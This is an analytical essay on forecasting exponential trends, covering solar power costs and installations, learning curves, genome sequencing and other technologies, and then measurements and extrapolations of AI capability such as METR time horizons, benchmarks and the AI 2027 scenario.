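The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. For years its main scenario assumed that the world would go on installing about as much solar capacity each year as it had just installed. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plots these projections on one chart, as a series of nearly flat lines beneath a steep curve of actual installations. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s* World Energy Outlook, points out that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the new data but hardly changed the trend. The 2018 edition even had yearly additions declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed about 100 gigawatts in 2018 and more than 600 in 2025.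 (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels produce their rated output only in full sun.)

If yearly additions stay constant, total capacity grows in a straight line, so the outlooks matched what Kurzweil calls the intuitive linear view. However, the agency's main scenario left out policies that governments had not yet announced, and the agency calls the results projections, not forecasts. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, which pv magazine summarises, examined every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate but those of solar power far too low.

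Commercial forecasters also tended to guess low. The research firm BloombergNEF admitted that its forecasts had almost always been close to or well below the actual figure, according to the trade publication PV Tech. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that the IEA raised its forecast for all renewable capacity added between 2022 and 2026 from 1,092 to about 1,920 gigawatts. Additions in 2024 and 2025 alone came to nearly 1,500 gigawatts.

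| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, 2019: new solar in 2021 | 124–157 GW | About 180 GW |
| IEA, 2020: all new renewables, 2022–26 | 1,092 GW | About 1,490 GW in 2024 and 2025 alone |
| BloombergNEF, early 2025: new solar in 2026 | 753 GW | 556 GW (estimate, November 2026) |
| IEA, late 2025: new solar in 2026 | Just over 500 GW | 547 GW (estimate, November 2026) |

Forecasts of cost were worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections, made by nine teams of modellers, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year and the largest was under 6 per cent, but costs fell by 15 per cent a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020. It actually cost about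 $20. Many of the models assumed minimum costs for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

In 2011 Kurzweil said that solar output had doubled every two years for twenty years and needed only eight more doublings to meet all the world's energy needs, which would take sixteen years, or about twenty if demand grew. Seven doublings would have multiplied output by 128 by 2025. It actually grew about 43-fold, doubling every 2.6 years, so extending his trend would have overstated 2025 output by a factor of three. A linear forecast would have been further off. If the world had kept installing solar at its 2011 rate, capacity in 2025 would have been only about a sixth of the real figure.

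Kurzweil also overestimated solar's starting share. If solar was eight doublings away from meeting all the world's energy needs in 2011, it already met 0.4 per cent of them, but that was roughly its share of electricity alone. In 2025 solar supplied a little over 8 per cent of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use.

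In 2026 the forecasters' errors changed direction, with BloombergNEF's forecast proving too high instead of too low. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that the firm cut its forecast for the year from 753 gigawatts to 649 and then to 584. Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) puts it at 556 by the end of November. The IEA expected 547, down 14 per cent from 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade. This was close to its forecast of a year earlier, reported in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. A forecaster who expects growth to stop every year will eventually be right, but the 2026 fall had a specific cause. China, which installs more than half of the world's new solar capacity, had begun to make producers sell their power on the open market, where it earns far less.

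There were also too few power lines. In the first half of 2026, China turned away enough clean electricity to supply Mexico for a year, according to Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026). Cheaper panels do little to solve this shortage and may make it worse.

It is too early to say whether solar has reached the middle of its S-curve. Yearly installations grew by 85 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect the world to install about as much in 2030 as it did in 2025, while the trade body SolarPower Europe expects about a third more, 864 gigawatts.

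### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. That percentage is the learning rate. If it is 20 per cent, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so an item that costs $100 at first costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three. After ten doublings it costs 0.8¹⁰ × $100, or about $11. As a formula,

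cost = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

where X is cumulative production, C₀ is the cost when production stood at X₀, and b is 0.32 for a learning rate of 20 per cent.

Each doubling of cumulative production requires as much new production as all previous production combined. If the first doubling takes the total from one gigawatt to two, the tenth takes it from 512 to 1,024. Under Wright's law, costs fall at a steady yearly rate only if production keeps growing exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 20 per cent learning rate lowers costs by about 10.6 per cent a year. If it doubles every six years, costs fall by only 3.7 per cent a year.

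Moore's law, in the general form that economists use, holds that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced. It is hard to tell apart from Wright's law when production grows exponentially, as it usually does in a successful young industry.

The slowdown in solar growth may help to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. The world had about 3,000 gigawatts of solar capacity in early 2026, and the IEA expects another 3,600 between 2026 and 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). Capacity would then slightly more than double in six years. With a 20 per cent learning rate, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by about 4 per cent a year, whereas Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at their long-run rate of about 10 per cent.

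Wright's law describes how costs fall as cumulative production rises, but it does not prove that production lowers costs. Manufacturers do learn from experience, but low prices also attract buyers, and research may be improving the product at the same time. Governments that subsidised solar panels in the 2000s were betting that more production would substantially lower costs. Prices then fell as they had hoped, but that doesn't show how far prices would have fallen without the subsidies.

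### Tests on dozens of technologies

One success could be luck, so several researchers have tested the method on many technologies at once. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer parts, power sources and beer. They chose a past date, fitted a formula only to the data from before it, and compared the formula's forecast with what happened next.

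Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A more complex formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This result suggests that a good fit to the past, which accounts for part of the appeal of Kurzweil's double exponential, is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's and Moore's laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the choice between them matters less than whether the technology keeps to its trend.

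Bill Gates said in 2010 that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Nagy and colleagues replied that many technologies improve exponentially, but much more slowly than computers. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the rates for a similar collection of technologies, and the figures below are based on those rates.

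| Technology | Average change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve | Typical yearly deviation from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months | Factor of 2.3 |
| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months | Factor of 1.4 |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months | Factor of 1.3 |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years | Factor of 1.2 |
| Milk (United States) | −2% | 35 years | Factor of 1.02 |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | Never | Factor of 1.2 |

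The technologies that improved fastest also deviated most from their trends. Those that most excite futurists are therefore the hardest to forecast, at least in cost.

Gates still had a point, because these collections are not a fair sample of all technologies. Researchers could include only technologies with good historical data. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because the data did not show clear improvement. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The tests support the claim that a technology that has improved exponentially for years will probably continue to do so for a while, but not that a new technology will start improving exponentially.

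### Forecasts with error bands

Farmer and Lafond's main contribution was to measure how quickly such forecasts become unreliable. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift. Each year the cost falls by its average percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. Shocks therefore accumulate. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

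τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks. The second comes from having measured the trend imperfectly, since a small error in the slope grows with every year of extrapolation.

With five past changes, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead. Taking square roots, the typical error is about nine times as large for the twenty-year forecast. With 33 past changes, the twenty-year figure falls to about 32, so the longer record almost halves the typical error. Farmer and Lafond checked their model against more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs. After they allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next, the model predicted the size of the errors well. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied.

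They then applied the method to solar modules, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. Their formula and estimates give these forecasts, in cents per watt at 2013 prices.

| Year | Central forecast | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 74 | 55 to 101 |
| 2018 | 50 | 19 to 128 |
| 2024 | 27 | 6 to 128 |
| 2030 | 15 | 2 to 118 |

The top of the range for 2030 is about sixty times the bottom, but the range is still useful. It implies about a 5 per cent chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013, so a government could have planned for cheaper solar power with some confidence, though not for a price of exactly 15 cents. By late 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, or roughly 7 cents at 2013 prices, which was far below the central forecast but just inside the range. Many of them were losing money at that price, so the price probably overstates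 the underlying progress.

Nagy and colleagues had also forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. They expected it to be 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They noted that large solar plants usually produce power for about two-thirds of the household cost, which gives 4 cents for 2020, with a range of 2 to 8. The actual world average for new large plants in 2020 was just under 6 cents.

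Way and colleagues used the same approach to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. If the world switches quickly, their 95 per cent range for solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. They conclude that a fast transition has roughly an 80 per cent chance of being cheaper than staying with fossil fuels, even without counting damage from climate change. When they tested their method on past data, most actual costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the predicted ranges. But the tests used the amounts actually installed, which forecasters can't know in advance. A forecast of the price in 2050 therefore also needs a forecast of production, and production forecasts can go wrong quickly, as they did in 2026.

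### Genome sequencing

In a 2005 talk, summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project to illustrate exponential growth. Ten years into the fifteen-year project, sceptics thought its slow progress was proving them right, but it finished on schedule. He also showed charts of falling sequencing costs and rising processor clock speeds, among many others, and said that none showed an overall slowdown. However, clock speeds had already levelled off, and sequencing costs were about to fall faster than their earlier trend.

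The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at laboratories it funded.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 33 months |

For the first six years, the cost of sequencing a genome fell at about the pace of Moore's law. Extending that trend in 2007 would have given a cost of about $1.3 million for 2011, nearly 170 times the actual cost. Extending the new, faster trend in 2011 would have given a one-dollar genome by early 2017, when the real cost was still above $1,000.

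The sudden fall came from laboratories switching to new machines around the start of 2008. The older machines read DNA fragments in narrow tubes, at most a few hundred at a time, while the new ones read millions at once on a single surface. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends as several S-curves laid end to end, much as Kurzweil does, and sequencing fits that description. But a forecaster could not have predicted from the 2001 to 2007 cost data when the next curve would start or how steep it would be.

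The later slowdown probably had two causes. Laboratories had already gained most of the savings from reading DNA fragments in parallel, and one company, Illumina, sold most of the machines and had little reason to cut prices. In 2022 a rival, Ultima Genomics, announced that it could sequence a genome for $100, and Illumina introduced a machine that it said could lower the price to $200. These figures leave out some costs that the institute counted, but they suggest that competition mattered.

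### Storage, speed and drugs

An exponential trend can also stop because customers no longer need more. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, gives the example of Apple's iPod. The first model held 5 gigabytes in 2001 and the largest held 160 in 2007, so capacity had doubled almost every year. Ten more yearly doublings would have produced an iPod with about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the largest iPhone that year held 256 gigabytes. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) explains that capacity grew exponentially until an iPod could hold a typical user's music and photos, then grew only slowly.

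Brooks's explanation is right for music players, though two other changes also contributed. Apple moved from miniature hard disks to flash memory, which was sturdier but cost more per gigabyte, and people began to stream music instead of storing it.

Growth in hard disk capacity slowed for a physical reason, despite strong demand for storage from data centres. The density of data on a disk had doubled roughly every year for a time, a pattern called Kryder's law. The largest disk held 1 terabyte in 2007. At that pace, the largest in 2025 would have held more than 260,000 terabytes, but it held 36. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip them and erase the data. Kurzweil's theory predicts a new paradigm at such a limit. Manufacturers planned one, with sturdier grains that a laser softens during writing, but it took many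 years longer than they had hoped.

Aircraft speeds stopped rising because of cost and law as well as physics. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour, and in 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, set a record of 2,193. That is an average of one doubling every twelve years. The 1976 record still stands, though another fifty years at the same rate would have raised it to about 41,000 miles an hour, fast enough to leave Earth. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so supersonic airliners burn far more fuel per passenger, and many countries banned them from flying over land because of the noise. Airlines bought planes that were cheaper to run instead. Aviation has improved a great deal since 1976 in ways that speed alone doesn't measure.

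In drug discovery, progress slowed instead of accelerating. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. One cause they proposed is that a new drug has to improve on all the good ones that already exist, many of which are now cheap. They also blamed stricter regulators, companies' habit of adding staff and money to every problem, and too much faith in testing huge numbers of chemicals against single molecules. The decline has eased since about 2010.

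Over the same decades, sequencing DNA and screening chemicals became far cheaper, but much of the cost of developing drugs lay in trials that failed because the drug didn't work well enough in people.

### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

In his 2005 talk, according to the Long Now Foundation, Kurzweil again complained that people mistake a short stretch of an exponential for a straight line. Psychologists have tested this and call the error exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index, which grew about 2.7-fold each year from 3 to 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years later without calculating. The correct value is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to estimate less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help,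 and neither did everyday experience with growth.

The bias also affects decisions about money. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in 2009 that American households that underestimated compound interest by more tended to borrow more and save less. In March 2020 Joris Lammers and two colleagues found that Americans thought the early spread of COVID-19 was closer to linear than it was. In that case, a short instruction did reduce the error.

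So Kurzweil is right about untrained intuition, but energy analysts forecast with software that compounds growth correctly. Way and colleagues attribute much of the error in the energy models to the modellers' own assumptions, such as floor prices and limits on how fast solar could spread. A feeling that growth ought to be linear may have made those assumptions seem reasonable, but the experiments can't show that it did.

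Experts are also sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. BloombergNEF's first forecast for solar in 2026 was about a third too high.

Unlike in real forecasting, the experimenter also decides that the growth will continue. A participant who saw disk capacities up to 2007 and guessed that the largest disk of 2025 would hold 50 terabytes would have scored as severely biased, even though the guess was nearly right.

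## Extrapolating AI progress, 2020 to 2026

Kurzweil used the price of calculations to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because nobody in 2005 had a lasting scale for measuring AI itself. Forecasters in the 2020s extend trends in what AI systems can do. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the best-known chart of such a trend, made by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, with Moore's law. Like Moore's law, the chart has become something of a target. AI companies compete for the highest score on it, and investors study it for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending.

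### Straight lines on a graph

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. The loss fell smoothly as they used bigger models, more text or more computing power. It was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training, so each tenfold increase in computing power lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. A graph of loss against computing power is therefore roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

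Forecasting AI progress from a scaling law requires an assumption about how fast computing will grow, because the law contains no dates. The law also doesn't specify what a model can do at a given loss, such as whether it can write a working program.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were making that computing power about three times as productive each year. This growth had taken AI from GPT-2 in 2019, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He argued that a similar jump by the end of 2027 could plausibly produce models able to do an AI researcher's job, and that people only had to believe in "straight lines on a graph" to expect this.

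His straight lines, though, tracked computing and algorithms, and the steps from preschooler to student to researcher were an analogy. This matters, Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability*, because claiming that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter". No measure of AI ability has that property.

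Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, based his forecasts on measured performance. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), he compared people who thought AI had stalled with those who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because case numbers were still small. He extended METR's trend in task length and predicted that models would handle tasks of a full working day by the middle of 2026, which they did by February. He also expected at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. Whether models have reached that level depends on the test. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in about 71 per cent of comparisons on short, well-specified office tasks, but models still do much worse on whole projects.

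Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if the exponential continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He called this uncertain but pointed to a decade of evidence. In a February 2026 interview, he said the exponential was close to its end, meaning that models were approaching the best human abilities, not that progress was about to stall. He has since argued for slowing down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, notes a new Amodei essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, that sets out what AI legislation should contain. Amodei's company sells the technology whose progress he forecasts, but that commercial interest does not obviously explain his call for restraint.

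### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests can't track progress for long because models soon answer nearly every question, and researchers then move to a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long people take to complete them.

The paper combined three sets of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest set had 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The hardest set had research problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours.

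METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the timing. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on estimates where it has no reliable timings. Each model then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate. If t is the time a person needs, the chance of success is

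1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points has a b of about 0.8 and implies that GPT-5 has a 66 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

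The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. At a 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports the original findings, which came from testing 13 models on 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would reach 167 hours, a working month, between late 2028 and early 2031.

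### Whether the line held

The original line proved too low. The table starts from 59 minutes in late February 2025 and extends the seven-month doubling time to later models. It also shows a four-month doubling time, the midpoint of the three-to-five-month range that METR had mentioned as a possible speed-up since 2024.

| Model and release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's measurement |
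|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.7 hours | 10 hours | About 16 hours |

The original trend line doesn't reach 12 hours until the spring of 2027, more than a year after Opus 4.6 did. The four-month line fit 2025 very well, but then it was also too low. This surprised even METR's staff. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, one of its researchers wrote that the old trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

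METR has revised the measurements several times. In January 2026, it enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. Part of this change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

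METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12 in March after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. In May it added Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test collection had too few tasks that the best models failed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) made another revision in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

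The error bars are wide. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January collection and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. But the seven-month line lies below even the bottom of that range, so the evidence that growth sped up at some point after 2023 is fairly good.

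*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the human timings matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that affects all models alike moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

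### Tidy tasks and real work

Many critics object to the tasks themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and says the group of human testers was small and biased. A program can score every task, few penalize mistakes, and none involve dealing with other people or agents. METR lists these differences from ordinary work in its own paper and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

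In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis also objected to using human time to measure difficulty. Models that could write long programs failed at some tasks that take a person seconds, such as counting the letters in a word. METR responds that, across its tasks, models do fail more often as the human time rises. That supports using the scale for software, but not for other kinds of work.

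Companies' own records now allow a direct comparison with real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the share of OpenAI's research tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the length of task agents complete 80 per cent of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty instructions and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's scale to current models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR bases task length on the time taken by people who are new to the project. An expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster, so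 the same task would count as much shorter. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the charts imply. This is true of the 80 per cent success horizon, but not clearly of the 50 per cent one. Fitting a curve of METR's type to the four percentages in the table puts OpenAI's 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough, since it uses two points for each month and extends them to shorter tasks, but it suggests that agents became able to do many more of the long tasks while still making avoidable mistakes on short ones.

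Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent success is a low bar. METR replies that its 80 per cent horizons, though shorter, have grown at a very similar rate, and that measuring 99 per cent horizons would require a large number of very short tasks. The curve for GPT-5 implies 99 per cent success only on tasks of about half a minute. Whether 50 per cent is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check the results. A programmer who can run a test and discard a bad attempt may be happy with it, but one who has to read every line to find the mistake may not save any time.

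A longer horizon could also cost more. If agents needed four times the computing for tasks twice as long, their cost per hour of human work replaced would double with every doubling of the horizon, and people would eventually be cheaper. In METR's original data, most successful runs were still far cheaper than people, with more than 80 per cent costing less than a tenth of an expert's pay for the same task. By October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day, up from $1,500 in September. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, as much as many of the researchers earn. This doesn't show that each task costs more, because researchers may be giving agents more to do.

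### Why scores flatten and horizons need not

A percentage score can't pass 100, so it has to flatten even if the underlying ability keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose a test consists entirely of eight-hour tasks, and a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. With the curve for GPT-5, the results are:

| Year | Time horizon | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 16% |
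| 1 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 64 hours | 84% |
| 3 | 512 hours | 97% |

The time horizon grows eightfold every year, but the score gains 34 points in each of the first two years and only 13 in the third. The score follows an exact S-curve over time, so its flattening is not evidence that progress has slowed. Unlike the score, a time horizon has no built-in ceiling, though anyone measuring it eventually runs out of long enough tasks, as METR did.

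Scores on two tests from 2025 and 2026 are still rising steeply. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months, from 1 success per 39 failures to 1 per 1.4.

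ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

These results don't mean that the models can do a researcher's job. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. It had given six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and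 had trouble picking out the important findings.

The gap is smallest where a computer can check the answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in the same month, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. The community around the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Developers can train models on such problems by rewarding correct answers millions of times, a method called reinforcement learning. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

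### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, assumed faster-than-exponential growth. In one version of the forecast behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next two take 3.6 and 3.24, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, which makes this a finite-time singularity. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eleven doublings, or 27 months on this curve, compared with 44 on an exponential curve where every doubling takes 4 months.

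*AI 2027* argues that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may take less time than the last, because later doublings may require fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project, for example, can usually manage a two-year one. The blogger titotal replied in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that such a curve largely fixes the conclusion in advance, because the date at which it becomes infinite depends on the first doubling time and how quickly doubling times shrink, not on how capable models are today. METR had also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

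GPT-5 seemed to show that AI was progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted. The scenario's curve reached an 80 per cent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes that August. A commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that anyone would release a model eight times better that year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that the horizon was doubling every 135 days, perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, but without a very large jump. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's group had published a new forecasting model that predicted the full automation of coding several years later than before.

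The commenter was right about 2025, but Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, by Naam's account, so the curve was off by only a few months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing in November that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all".

The scenario's later figures look less accurate. Its curve reaches tasks several months long by late 2026, but Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best available models can handle tasks of only 30 to 40 hours. Naam estimates that the curve is more than 100 times too high for real work inside AI companies.

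### Growth from spending

Extrapolating any of these trends is risky without knowing what drives them. Under a scaling law, steady improvement requires computing power to keep multiplying, and most of that growth has come from larger budgets. Forecasters expected the five largest American technology firms to double their investment to about $760 billion in 2026. Five more annual doublings would bring the figure to $24 trillion, most of what the American economy produces in a year. Progress that depends on such growth has to slow well before then, unless chips or algorithms improve faster.

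Spending on reinforcement learning could grow much faster than total spending on computing for a while. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast growth since 2024 will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of that total. A company that devotes 1 per cent of its computing to a method can increase that share tenfold without much effect on its other work, but a second tenfold increase would use all of its computing.

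Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that the source of progress has changed considerably. They show the loss of its models after pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text and which the original scaling laws describe. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Most of that gain must have come from later training and from letting models reason at length before answering. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data. If the figures are right, they resemble Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, in which a new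 source of improvement takes over when an old one stalls.

### Growth from feedback

Better AI would speed up the research that produces the next AI. This feedback could accelerate progress even on a constant budget. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and AI researchers now usually call it recursive self-improvement.

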